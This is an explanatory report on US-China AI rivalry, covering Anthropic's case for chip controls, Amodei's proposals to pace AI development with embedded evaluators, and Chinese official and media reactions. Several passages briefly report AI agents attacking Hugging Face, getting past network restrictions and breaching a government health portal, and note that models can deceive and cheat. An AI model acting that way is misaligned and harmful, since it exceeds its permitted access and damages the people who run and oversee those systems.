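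Sharing safety methods is also a less drastic remedy for poor safety practice than a chip embargo. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI systems more reliable. Better methods wouldn't stop the Chinese government from using AI for repression, so the argument for keeping China behind has to depend mainly on that concern.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Anthropic's best answer is that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into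 attacks. That is a real danger, but it falls well short of military domination.

### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the conditions for developing more powerful models. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

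The change follows from Anthropic's argument that if a careful lab stops while a careless one is just behind, the careless one will take the lead and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic also expects developers to neglect safety when the race is close, which is when the new policy releases it from its promise. The policy also depends on how far Chinese developers lag behind, which nobody can measure precisely. Professional evaluators' estimates range from four to eight months.

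An American AI company's nearest competitor may be another American company. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five in the US that could make models at or near the frontier. A two-year lead over China would give Anthropic no lead over OpenAI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other labs in 2024 and said that commercial timelines were taking priority over safety. Their accounts are some of the best evidence that competition makes companies less cautious, but they described commercial pressure, which tighter chip controls would not have relieved.

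*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related theoretical result, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A national lead gives American companies extra time only if something stops them from racing one another. Amodei has always wanted the law to do this, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legislation that would include compulsory testing and limits on how far AI can speed up its own development. Until Congress passes something like it, the labs depend on voluntary restraint.

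OpenAI and Anthropic both showed some restraint in August and September 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also held its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, OpenAI paused further training and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

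These pauses are better evidence than any essay, because they gave competitors time to use. They also count somewhat against Anthropic's claim that safety needs a very large lead, since both companies stopped some of their work when the lead over China was six to eight months and strong domestic rivals were much closer. But the August pauses were partial and lasted weeks, and OpenAI's followed incidents. Six months of planned safety work, with no emergency to force it, would be a much larger sacrifice, and no lab is known to have made it.

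Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also admits that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

### Does a lead bring bargaining power?

Anthropic writes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A government that is falling behind has more to gain from access to American technology, so Washington could trade chips or models for safety commitments. It couldn't do that if China already had equivalents.

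A large lead can also make a deal less attractive to both sides. The leader may see no need to compromise, and the follower may suspect that any agreement would keep it behind permanently. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei has mentioned as a precedent, began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. Neither case supports the idea that superiority brings agreement, though two cases are limited evidence and AI differs from nuclear weapons in many ways.

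Recent events also give little support to the idea that cooperation must wait for a larger American lead. In September 2026, when the lead was far shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement. The channel is a modest commitment, and a larger lead might still help to secure a more demanding one.

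### The security dilemma

Critics of the coalition of democracies say it would create a security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to protect itself, another can't tell whether those steps are preparations for an attack, and its response leaves both less safe. Even if an American government believed it was only preventing Chinese dominance, Beijing would see it as a rival seeking dominance. Amodei's proposal to use military superiority as leverage makes that suspicion reasonable. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

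China might react to falling behind by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or putting pressure on Taiwan's chip factories before the gap became too wide. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals that would use the threat of attacks on a rival's data centres to enforce an agreement between the US and China.

Amodei replies that the rivalry already exists. He told ChinaTalk that two adversaries with very different systems of government would race to build the technology "by default". Beijing also began its main chip programmes years before the export controls, so it would not necessarily ease off if the United States held back.

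This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the United States could end the competition by being friendlier, but it doesn't show that China would respond to a rapidly growing two-year gap as calmly as it has to the present one. The risk also depends on what the United States does with its lead. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Repairing a web browser threatens nobody, but a stated aim of military superiority is much harder to present as defensive.

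### Does talk of a race create one?

Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this description, arguing that one country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, so the two choices aren't independent. A country that held back might therefore face a slower rival and a smaller risk of disaster. They also think supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning.

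Other critics object mainly to the language. The blogger thezvi supports export controls but doesn't think "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study that found negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. He would rather stress what both countries stand to lose.

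Anthropic replies that Beijing was already determined to lead in AI and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The reply is convincing about China's overall ambitions, which don't depend on an American company's essays, but less convincing as a defense of Anthropic's tone. In its May paper, Anthropic cautions against the word "race" but still warns of a "neck-and-neck race" with China. Falcucci concedes that the study he cites was about the public, not political leaders. But elected leaders have to answer to the public, and harsh language makes compromise harder to defend. Anthropic could drop its harshest language without weakening its case for chip controls, as thezvi's position shows.

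### Can a lead make AI safe for good?

Any lead over China is temporary. Suppose an American lab has an 18-month lead and spends it learning to control a very powerful system. If a Chinese lab then reaches the same level without having learned anything from the American work, the lead has only postponed the danger.

Amodei has three answers. He hopes that safety methods will spread, including to China, and Anthropic publishes research partly for that reason. He also argues, in the second part of his essay, that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. Finally, he thinks slowing down is far more useful now than in 2023, when it made little sense because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of powerful ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes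 that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The last answer is the strongest, because it explains what the labs would do with the time. The answer about defence works better for some dangers than others. Defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws, but Amodei himself has written that attackers have the advantage in biology, since a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to be organised. Safety methods will spread only if Chinese labs choose to use them, and the experiment on falling behind suggests that a lab in second place would be tempted not to.

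The argument is weakest if the safety work fails. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But if only the leader stopped, the follower would reach the same dangerous point within months or years. The United States would then have to negotiate an agreement with the country it had been trying to hold back, while its lead was running out.

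## Can a company seek a slowdown with China while asking to restrict its chips?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and hold as large a lead as possible. Whether the two requests are compatible depends on what kind of slowdown he wants and what Beijing would get for joining it.

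Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks companies that coordinate could do this without giving up their commercial position or the American lead.

### The employees' letter

The phrase comes from "Pacing the Frontier", the July open letter that asked Washington to help build an international framework for pacing AI. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed it. Reece (2026) quotes a cautious line from the letter on his blog, which says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. This leaves room for a government to prepare the option without ever using it.

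Amodei wanted companies to slow down now for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and he thought progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He didn't derive that timeframe from any measurement, so it is better read as a statement of alarm than as a forecast.

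He was also under pressure from his former staff. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). The essay appeared four days later.

### Three steps, and how to check them

Amodei proposed three steps, which he thought could happen out of order:

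1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps to assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
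3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison works well within one country, where the supervisor and the bank answer to the same state, but badly between two. For evaluators to verify a joint slowdown, DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to admit people whom Washington trusts, and Anthropic would have to admit people whom Beijing trusts. Anthropic won't even sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies, so it's hard to imagine it agreeing to this.

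The blogger thezvi writes that American labs have given evaluators some access, but not everything that employee-like access implies, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. A Chinese lab would have the same worry about American inspectors, and would also fear spying.

Other kinds of verification may be easier. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster development of technology that would let "mutually distrustful parties" check each other's compliance. This implies that existing tools aren't good enough yet, which is a problem for any slowdown with China, whatever happens to the chip trade.

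### What Amodei asked of Washington

Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", the autocracy with by far the most advanced AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He wanted a crackdown on smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation.

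He expected the American lead to widen significantly over the next three to five years if the government and the companies did all this well. He called those years the window when AI matters most geopolitically. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, published the passage in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), its version of a Global Times article.

Three to five years from September 2026 is 2029 to 2031, later than the windows Amodei and Anthropic had used before, which ended between 2026 and 2028. Epoch AI's forecast that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips covered the earlier dates fairly well, but gives less support to a plan that depends on China remaining short of chips until 2031.

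### What changed in Part 2

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* came out in November and is mostly about American law. Amodei outlines a bill with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

His September summary of the third step referred to authoritarian governments in general and did not mention chips. In November he reworded the step, writing that the United States should pursue coordination on AI safety with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Export controls are now part of the plan for cooperation, and nothing in the wording suggests that Washington should offer to relax them. In a footnote he applauded the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China.

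Amodei also backed three bills on the chip trade: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. According to thezvi, he argued that the United States has other ways to slow or restrain China, and that its lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is a sensible reply to people who say any caution at home will let China overtake the United States, but it weakens his safety argument for widening the lead. If the current lead already allows reasonable precautions, safety gives less reason to seek a much larger one, and the case for widening it has to depend more on fear of Chinese power.

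Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, China's absence is the main obstacle to a pause. But he may oppose one anyway because he values AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely, in which case even a perfect agreement with Beijing would not change his position.

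### How the other executives replied

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk joined the call to slow down within days. OpenAI also committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Joining the call was a smaller change of position for Altman than it might appear, because OpenAI had already proposed an international body that could slow development. Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's plan but thought its details needed refining, while Zuckerberg resisted it.

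Meta's leaders differ in what they say about the danger, though. On 22 November its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could stay in control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He wanted AI researchers to leave what he called the default path, but that doesn't amount to endorsing a coordinated slowdown.

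None of the four executives is known to have said whether seeking a slowdown with China is compatible with denying it chips. Amodei has not played down his support for chip restrictions, and told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026) holds this remark against him in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Shultz thinks Amodei is agitating for an AI cold war while denying that he is, and was relieved that Altman, not Amodei, would reportedly attend the White House dinner for Xi Jinping.

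### How the two requests could fit together

Anthropic's general argument is that a lead gives the United States bargaining power and time to be careful. Noahpinion recommends extending the lead over China for both reasons. The same list recommends diplomacy to keep open the option of cooperating on the risks of automated AI research, so Noahpinion evidently considers the two compatible. A government that doesn't know whether talks will succeed may reasonably want to prepare for both outcomes.

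A worldwide slowdown requires Chinese labs to slow down too, which could happen because Beijing agrees to it or because a chip shortage forces it. Chip controls don't require Beijing's agreement or inspections in China, only the ability to keep the chips out. Someone who cares mainly about how fast dangerous capabilities arrive could therefore see the controls as a way to achieve China's part of the slowdown.

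But chip controls only affect how fast Chinese labs progress. A lab short of chips has no more reason to test its models than before, and perhaps less if it feels it can't spare the computation. Embedded evaluators and common standards are supposed to change how labs behave, and Washington can't impose them on Chinese companies by withholding chips.

### What slowing down would do to the lead

In December 2026 ChinaTalk tried to work out what would happen to Chinese AI if the American labs slowed down. It combined estimates of how much Chinese labs gain from American work with earlier proposals for how the United States might slow down, including one by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment.

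It begins by estimating that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind, roughly in line with Epoch AI's average, and that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following. The second figure draws on work by the think tank IFP. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP thinks the American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

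ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the United States limits what the labs can use, for instance by capping their compute or how much they use AI to automate AI research. In the other, labs keep building at full speed but hold each new model back longer for testing.

#### Less compute

ChinaTalk expects the United States to keep a lead, though a smaller one, under limits on compute, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute. A lab that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its progress.

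IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. A 16-to-one compute ratio is four doublings. If four doublings give a 13-month lead, each gives about 3.25 months. An American lab that gave up half its compute would lose one doubling, and one that gave up three quarters would lose two. The remaining lead depends on how much distillation helps the Chinese lab. Distillation might always close 6.5 months of the gap, or it might always close half of it, because a Chinese lab has less to learn from a rival that is only slightly ahead.

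| American compute kept | Ratio to Chinese compute | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

Neither ChinaTalk nor IFP makes these predictions, and the figures are less precise than they look. They still support ChinaTalk's verdict for a moderate cut, because giving up half the compute leaves a lead in both columns. The verdict could begin to fail if the cut were three quarters, which may not leave a lead in both.

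The best argument for Amodei's combination of requests rests on the same arithmetic. If tighter controls could halve the compute available to Chinese labs, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would double, so American labs could run on half of theirs and keep their current lead. Such a cut is plausible because Chinese labs rent much of their compute abroad, and Washington began to restrict those rentals in November 2026. But it would take time, and the Chinese government probably wouldn't regard it as cooperation.

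#### Later releases

A delay in releases affects the lead differently. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and would normally release it in March, and a Chinese lab matches it in September, six months after the release. Now suppose the American lab delays the release by six months, to September.

If the Chinese lab can't make progress without the released model, its own version is delayed until the following March. The public still sees a six-month gap, but the gap between the labs' in-house models grows from eight months to 14. If the Chinese lab needs nothing from the Americans, it still finishes in September, and customers see two equally good models appear at once. Even then, the American lab has had its model since January and has been working on the next one.

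Real Chinese labs are somewhere in between, so the true gap would probably hold or grow, even though American labs would look weaker in public than they were. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese competitors would get all the sales American labs lost.

#### The assumptions

These results depend on three assumptions: the past relation between compute and capability continues, a newly constrained American lab would lose ground at about the historical rate, and Chinese labs don't have a large and lasting advantage in using compute efficiently. ChinaTalk credits Chinese labs with some remarkable efficiency gains, but it accepts the argument of Epoch AI's Anson Ho that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better methods faster. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, and they can also copy Chinese discoveries.

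The distillation estimate is the weakest part. IFP based it on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, and other estimates vary widely. ChinaTalk suspects that being a follower helps by more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one of the benefits. ChinaTalk also adds two months to the lead to account for models that American labs keep in-house.

Those two adjustments are hard to reconcile with the headline figures. A lead of seven months, plus two for unreleased models and at least 6.5 for following, comes to more than 15 months, not 13 or 14. If the compute advantage is worth only 13 months and the true lead is nine, then following is worth about four. The difference matters for policy because delaying a release sets back Chinese labs less if they gain only four months from American models than if they gain seven.

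The benefits of following may also be shrinking. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says that testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary.

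ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with staying ahead than many people think, so the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The evidence supports this reasonably well for a moderate slowdown. But the conclusion is about who would be ahead, so it doesn't refute Hassabis's view that a pause by the West alone would be no use for making the world safe.

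### Would China agree to stay second?

The chip controls are a bigger problem for Amodei's third step, which needs Beijing's consent. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein, writing on the legal site Lawfare in October, assume that China won't sign a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. They argue that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back Chinese AI, to get a deal in which both sides slow down. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would ease the pressure in return for China pacing itself.

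Their premise is plausible. If both countries agreed to halve their compute, the ratio between them would stay at 16 to one. Both would progress more slowly, and Beijing would in effect be promising not to catch up. The same compute limit for both countries would be fairer from Beijing's point of view, but it would let Chinese labs catch up, and Amodei rules out any slowdown that gives up the American lead.

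A threat to restrict its chips could make Beijing more willing to sign a slowdown agreement by making the alternative worse, but only if signing removes the threat. If Washington will restrict chips whether or not China slows down, China would give up speed by agreeing and gain nothing on chips. Amodei describes roughly this position when he writes of coordinating with China while holding the line. The bargaining power he expects from the lead would then have to come from something else Washington could offer, such as access to American models or a share of AI's medical and economic benefits.

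Amodei's one good reply is that China might want a slowdown for its own sake. A government that fears losing control of AI, or fears what terrorists could do with it, may accept limits even while it is behind and under sanctions. Those fears are probably enough for narrow agreements on biological weapons or on reporting accidents, since the weaker side gives up very little by joining them. They are much less likely to be enough for a general slowdown, which would take away China's chance to catch up during the years he calls decisive.

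Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Sputnik, called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing and also wants to slow its progress. The two aims are logically compatible, since countries can restrict a rival's weapons industry while negotiating arms limits with it. The practical objection is stronger, because successful negotiators usually offer something in return for what they ask.

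Amodei's requests for a slowdown and for chip controls are therefore compatible if the United States and its allies slow down alone, and they need not prevent limited safety agreements with Beijing. They conflict if he wants a slowdown negotiated with China, unless Washington is willing to bargain over chip controls. Amodei has named political conditions for joining his coalition of democracies, but he is not known to have said what verified slowdown, if any, would be enough for China to get more chips.

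### How Trump answered

President Trump quickly rejected the slowdown. On 14 September he said the demand for his administration to intervene was part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS. He apparently didn't accept that the United States could slow down and stay ahead, or that restricting China would offset the slowdown.

Yet he and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out. But by September Trump had refrained from harsher action against smuggling in South-East Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models.

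Part of the reason is that China can retaliate. It controls supplies of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. In a truce the year before, it had agreed to keep supplying them in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully", and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. This weakens Salib and Goldstein's plan, because China could respond to a threat to throttle its AI industry by threatening to throttle America's.

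The Trump administration's 16 November rule on foreign data centres requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But the same week, Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. He is more willing than Amodei to bargain with chips, but he has shown no interest in getting a slowdown in return.

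He also ruled out the kind of institution a joint slowdown would need. In Shenzhen, where he met Xi on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but acknowledged that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it" (VOA).

### What the two governments are discussing

Governments rather than companies would have to negotiate a slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would write a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports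 in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That might make the safety talks easier, but it would also make it harder to offer chip exports in return for restraint.

The first talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American and Chinese accounts differ on terminology and on which talks were the first. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua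 kept using the term "AI". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the American administration called the November talks the inaugural ones, although the Chinese ministry had already counted the September talks as the first round.

The incident channel is the most concrete part. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be that an AI agent had broken into websites or other online systems in either country. The Hugging Face attack was this kind of incident, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. For the channel to work, Triolo says, each government would have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.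 Chan expects them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Most of this was still undecided in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on the 17th that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After speaking to people close to the negotiations, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian had proposed in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to. It also wanted to include other countries in the discussion.

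Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing comes closest to Amodei's plan, since labs that must test models thoroughly may have to release them later. But sharing practices doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them, and neither government's published agenda included a limit on the speed of AI development.

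Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Bessent told CNBC. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He thinks governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Working these out would be a useful task for the dialogue and wouldn't require either country to reveal its best models.

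Chips remained in dispute throughout. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders exchanged warm words but did not settle their dispute over export controls, and China's summary of the meeting did not mention AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, had already warned that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. His assessment gives some support to Amodei's view that a larger lead would help negotiations, though China's belief that it can catch up could equally explain why Beijing would refuse a treaty that fixed its present position.

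On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November, and that preparations were being made through the trade negotiations led by Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. There is no known public confirmation that the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result.

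## How do Chinese officials, media and researchers read these positions?

Anthropic has drawn sharp criticism in China. Officials have called its warnings fearmongering, state newspapers describe its plan for slower AI development as a cover for containing China, and scholars look for the business interest behind its proposals. Yet several of these critics also say that AI is dangerous and that China and the United States should cooperate on it.

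Statements by Chinese officials, media and researchers are different kinds of evidence. A Foreign Ministry spokesman gives the government's public position. State newspapers show which arguments the Communist Party is content to see in print, and their English editions show what it wants foreigners to hear. University researchers have more freedom, and some meet Americans in unofficial talks, but they work for state institutions. Employees who quit a lab speak only for themselves, though they have seen it from the inside.

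### What officials object to, and what they fear

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development and tighter limits on China's access to chips, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about it. According to KPBS, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, described the reply on the Trivium China Podcast as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. The words KPBS quotes don't mention a slowdown, so Beijing may not have ruled one out.

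The day before, Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, had published his own essay about AI. He warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. Citing the abilities of models from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. He also accused certain nations of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. According to the Associated Press, he wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks.

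Chen had probably written most of this before he could have read Amodei's essay, so it is better evidence of what his ministry fears than of how the ministry reads Anthropic. His argument is still strikingly like Amodei's, because both men think AI is most dangerous in the hands of a hostile foreign power and conclude that their own country needs protection. Anthropic asks what Beijing would have done if a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, while Chen worries about what Washington can do now that an American lab has built it.

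He has some grounds for worry. In July the state-run Science and Technology Daily (2026) picked up a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency had partnered with Anthropic to use Mythos in offensive cyber missions. The newspaper contrasted this with China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for all countries to be prudent about military AI. An appeal to other countries is little evidence of what China's own army and hackers do. But if an American spy agency does use Anthropic's best hacking model to attack foreign networks, the company will struggle to persuade Beijing that the American lead is defensive.

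### The terms that Yuyuan Tantian set

The most detailed statement close to the government came two weeks earlier from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking. Its post of 30 August, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", set out two conditions for serious talks on AI:

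1. The United States must prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.
2. The participants must jointly draw the line between real security threats and ordinary technological competition.

The account accused Washington of trying to make its own safety boundaries the default rules for everyone, and of asking China to accept an order "partly defined by American companies". This objection is stronger than the charge of greed because it would hold even if Amodei were sincere. Americans and their partners would write the first rules both in his coalition of democracies and in the standards bodies that Altman and Hassabis have proposed.

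The first condition was awkward for Washington, since President Trump has resisted calls to regulate AI. But it can't have been very firm, because the two governments held their first talks the following month, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry. Beijing may have used the post to improve its bargaining position, or the account that published it may have taken a stricter line than the officials it usually echoes.

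Yuyuan Tantian (2026) credits Anthropic with astonishing technical strength and reports that 39% of the world's developers, and 47% of America's, use its programming tool, Claude Code. It then asks how a company convinced that it was saving humanity came to stand for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". As part of its answer, it cites a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent.

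The warning implies that a number of people in China use Claude Code despite Anthropic's ban. To enforce the ban, Anthropic needs to know where its users are and whom they work for. It might call collecting this information compliance, but to users it can look like spying. It is still fair to ask whether Anthropic obtained their consent, and the company did not immediately answer Bloomberg's request for comment.

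### What the state newspapers argue

On 13 September an editorial in the Global Times, a newspaper under the party's People's Daily, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Some reports wrongly credited the phrase to Xi Jinping. As quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the paper said that Amodei's true aims were to curb Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly on cutting-edge AI and exclude China from global AI governance. It called this "hypocritical and short-sighted" and argued that leaving China out would make people more likely to lose control of AI.

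According to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the editorial accuses Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. It lists three measures as his hidden agenda: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, a crackdown on distillation, and better security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights.

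The charge about the order of events is fairly accurate. Anthropic wrote in May that safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead, and Amodei called in his September essay for measures that would widen the lead. But he published these proposals under his own name, so the agenda was hardly hidden. It is also odd to object to protecting weights from theft, since that would disadvantage China only if someone there planned to steal them. And Amodei had written that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exclude it entirely from global governance.

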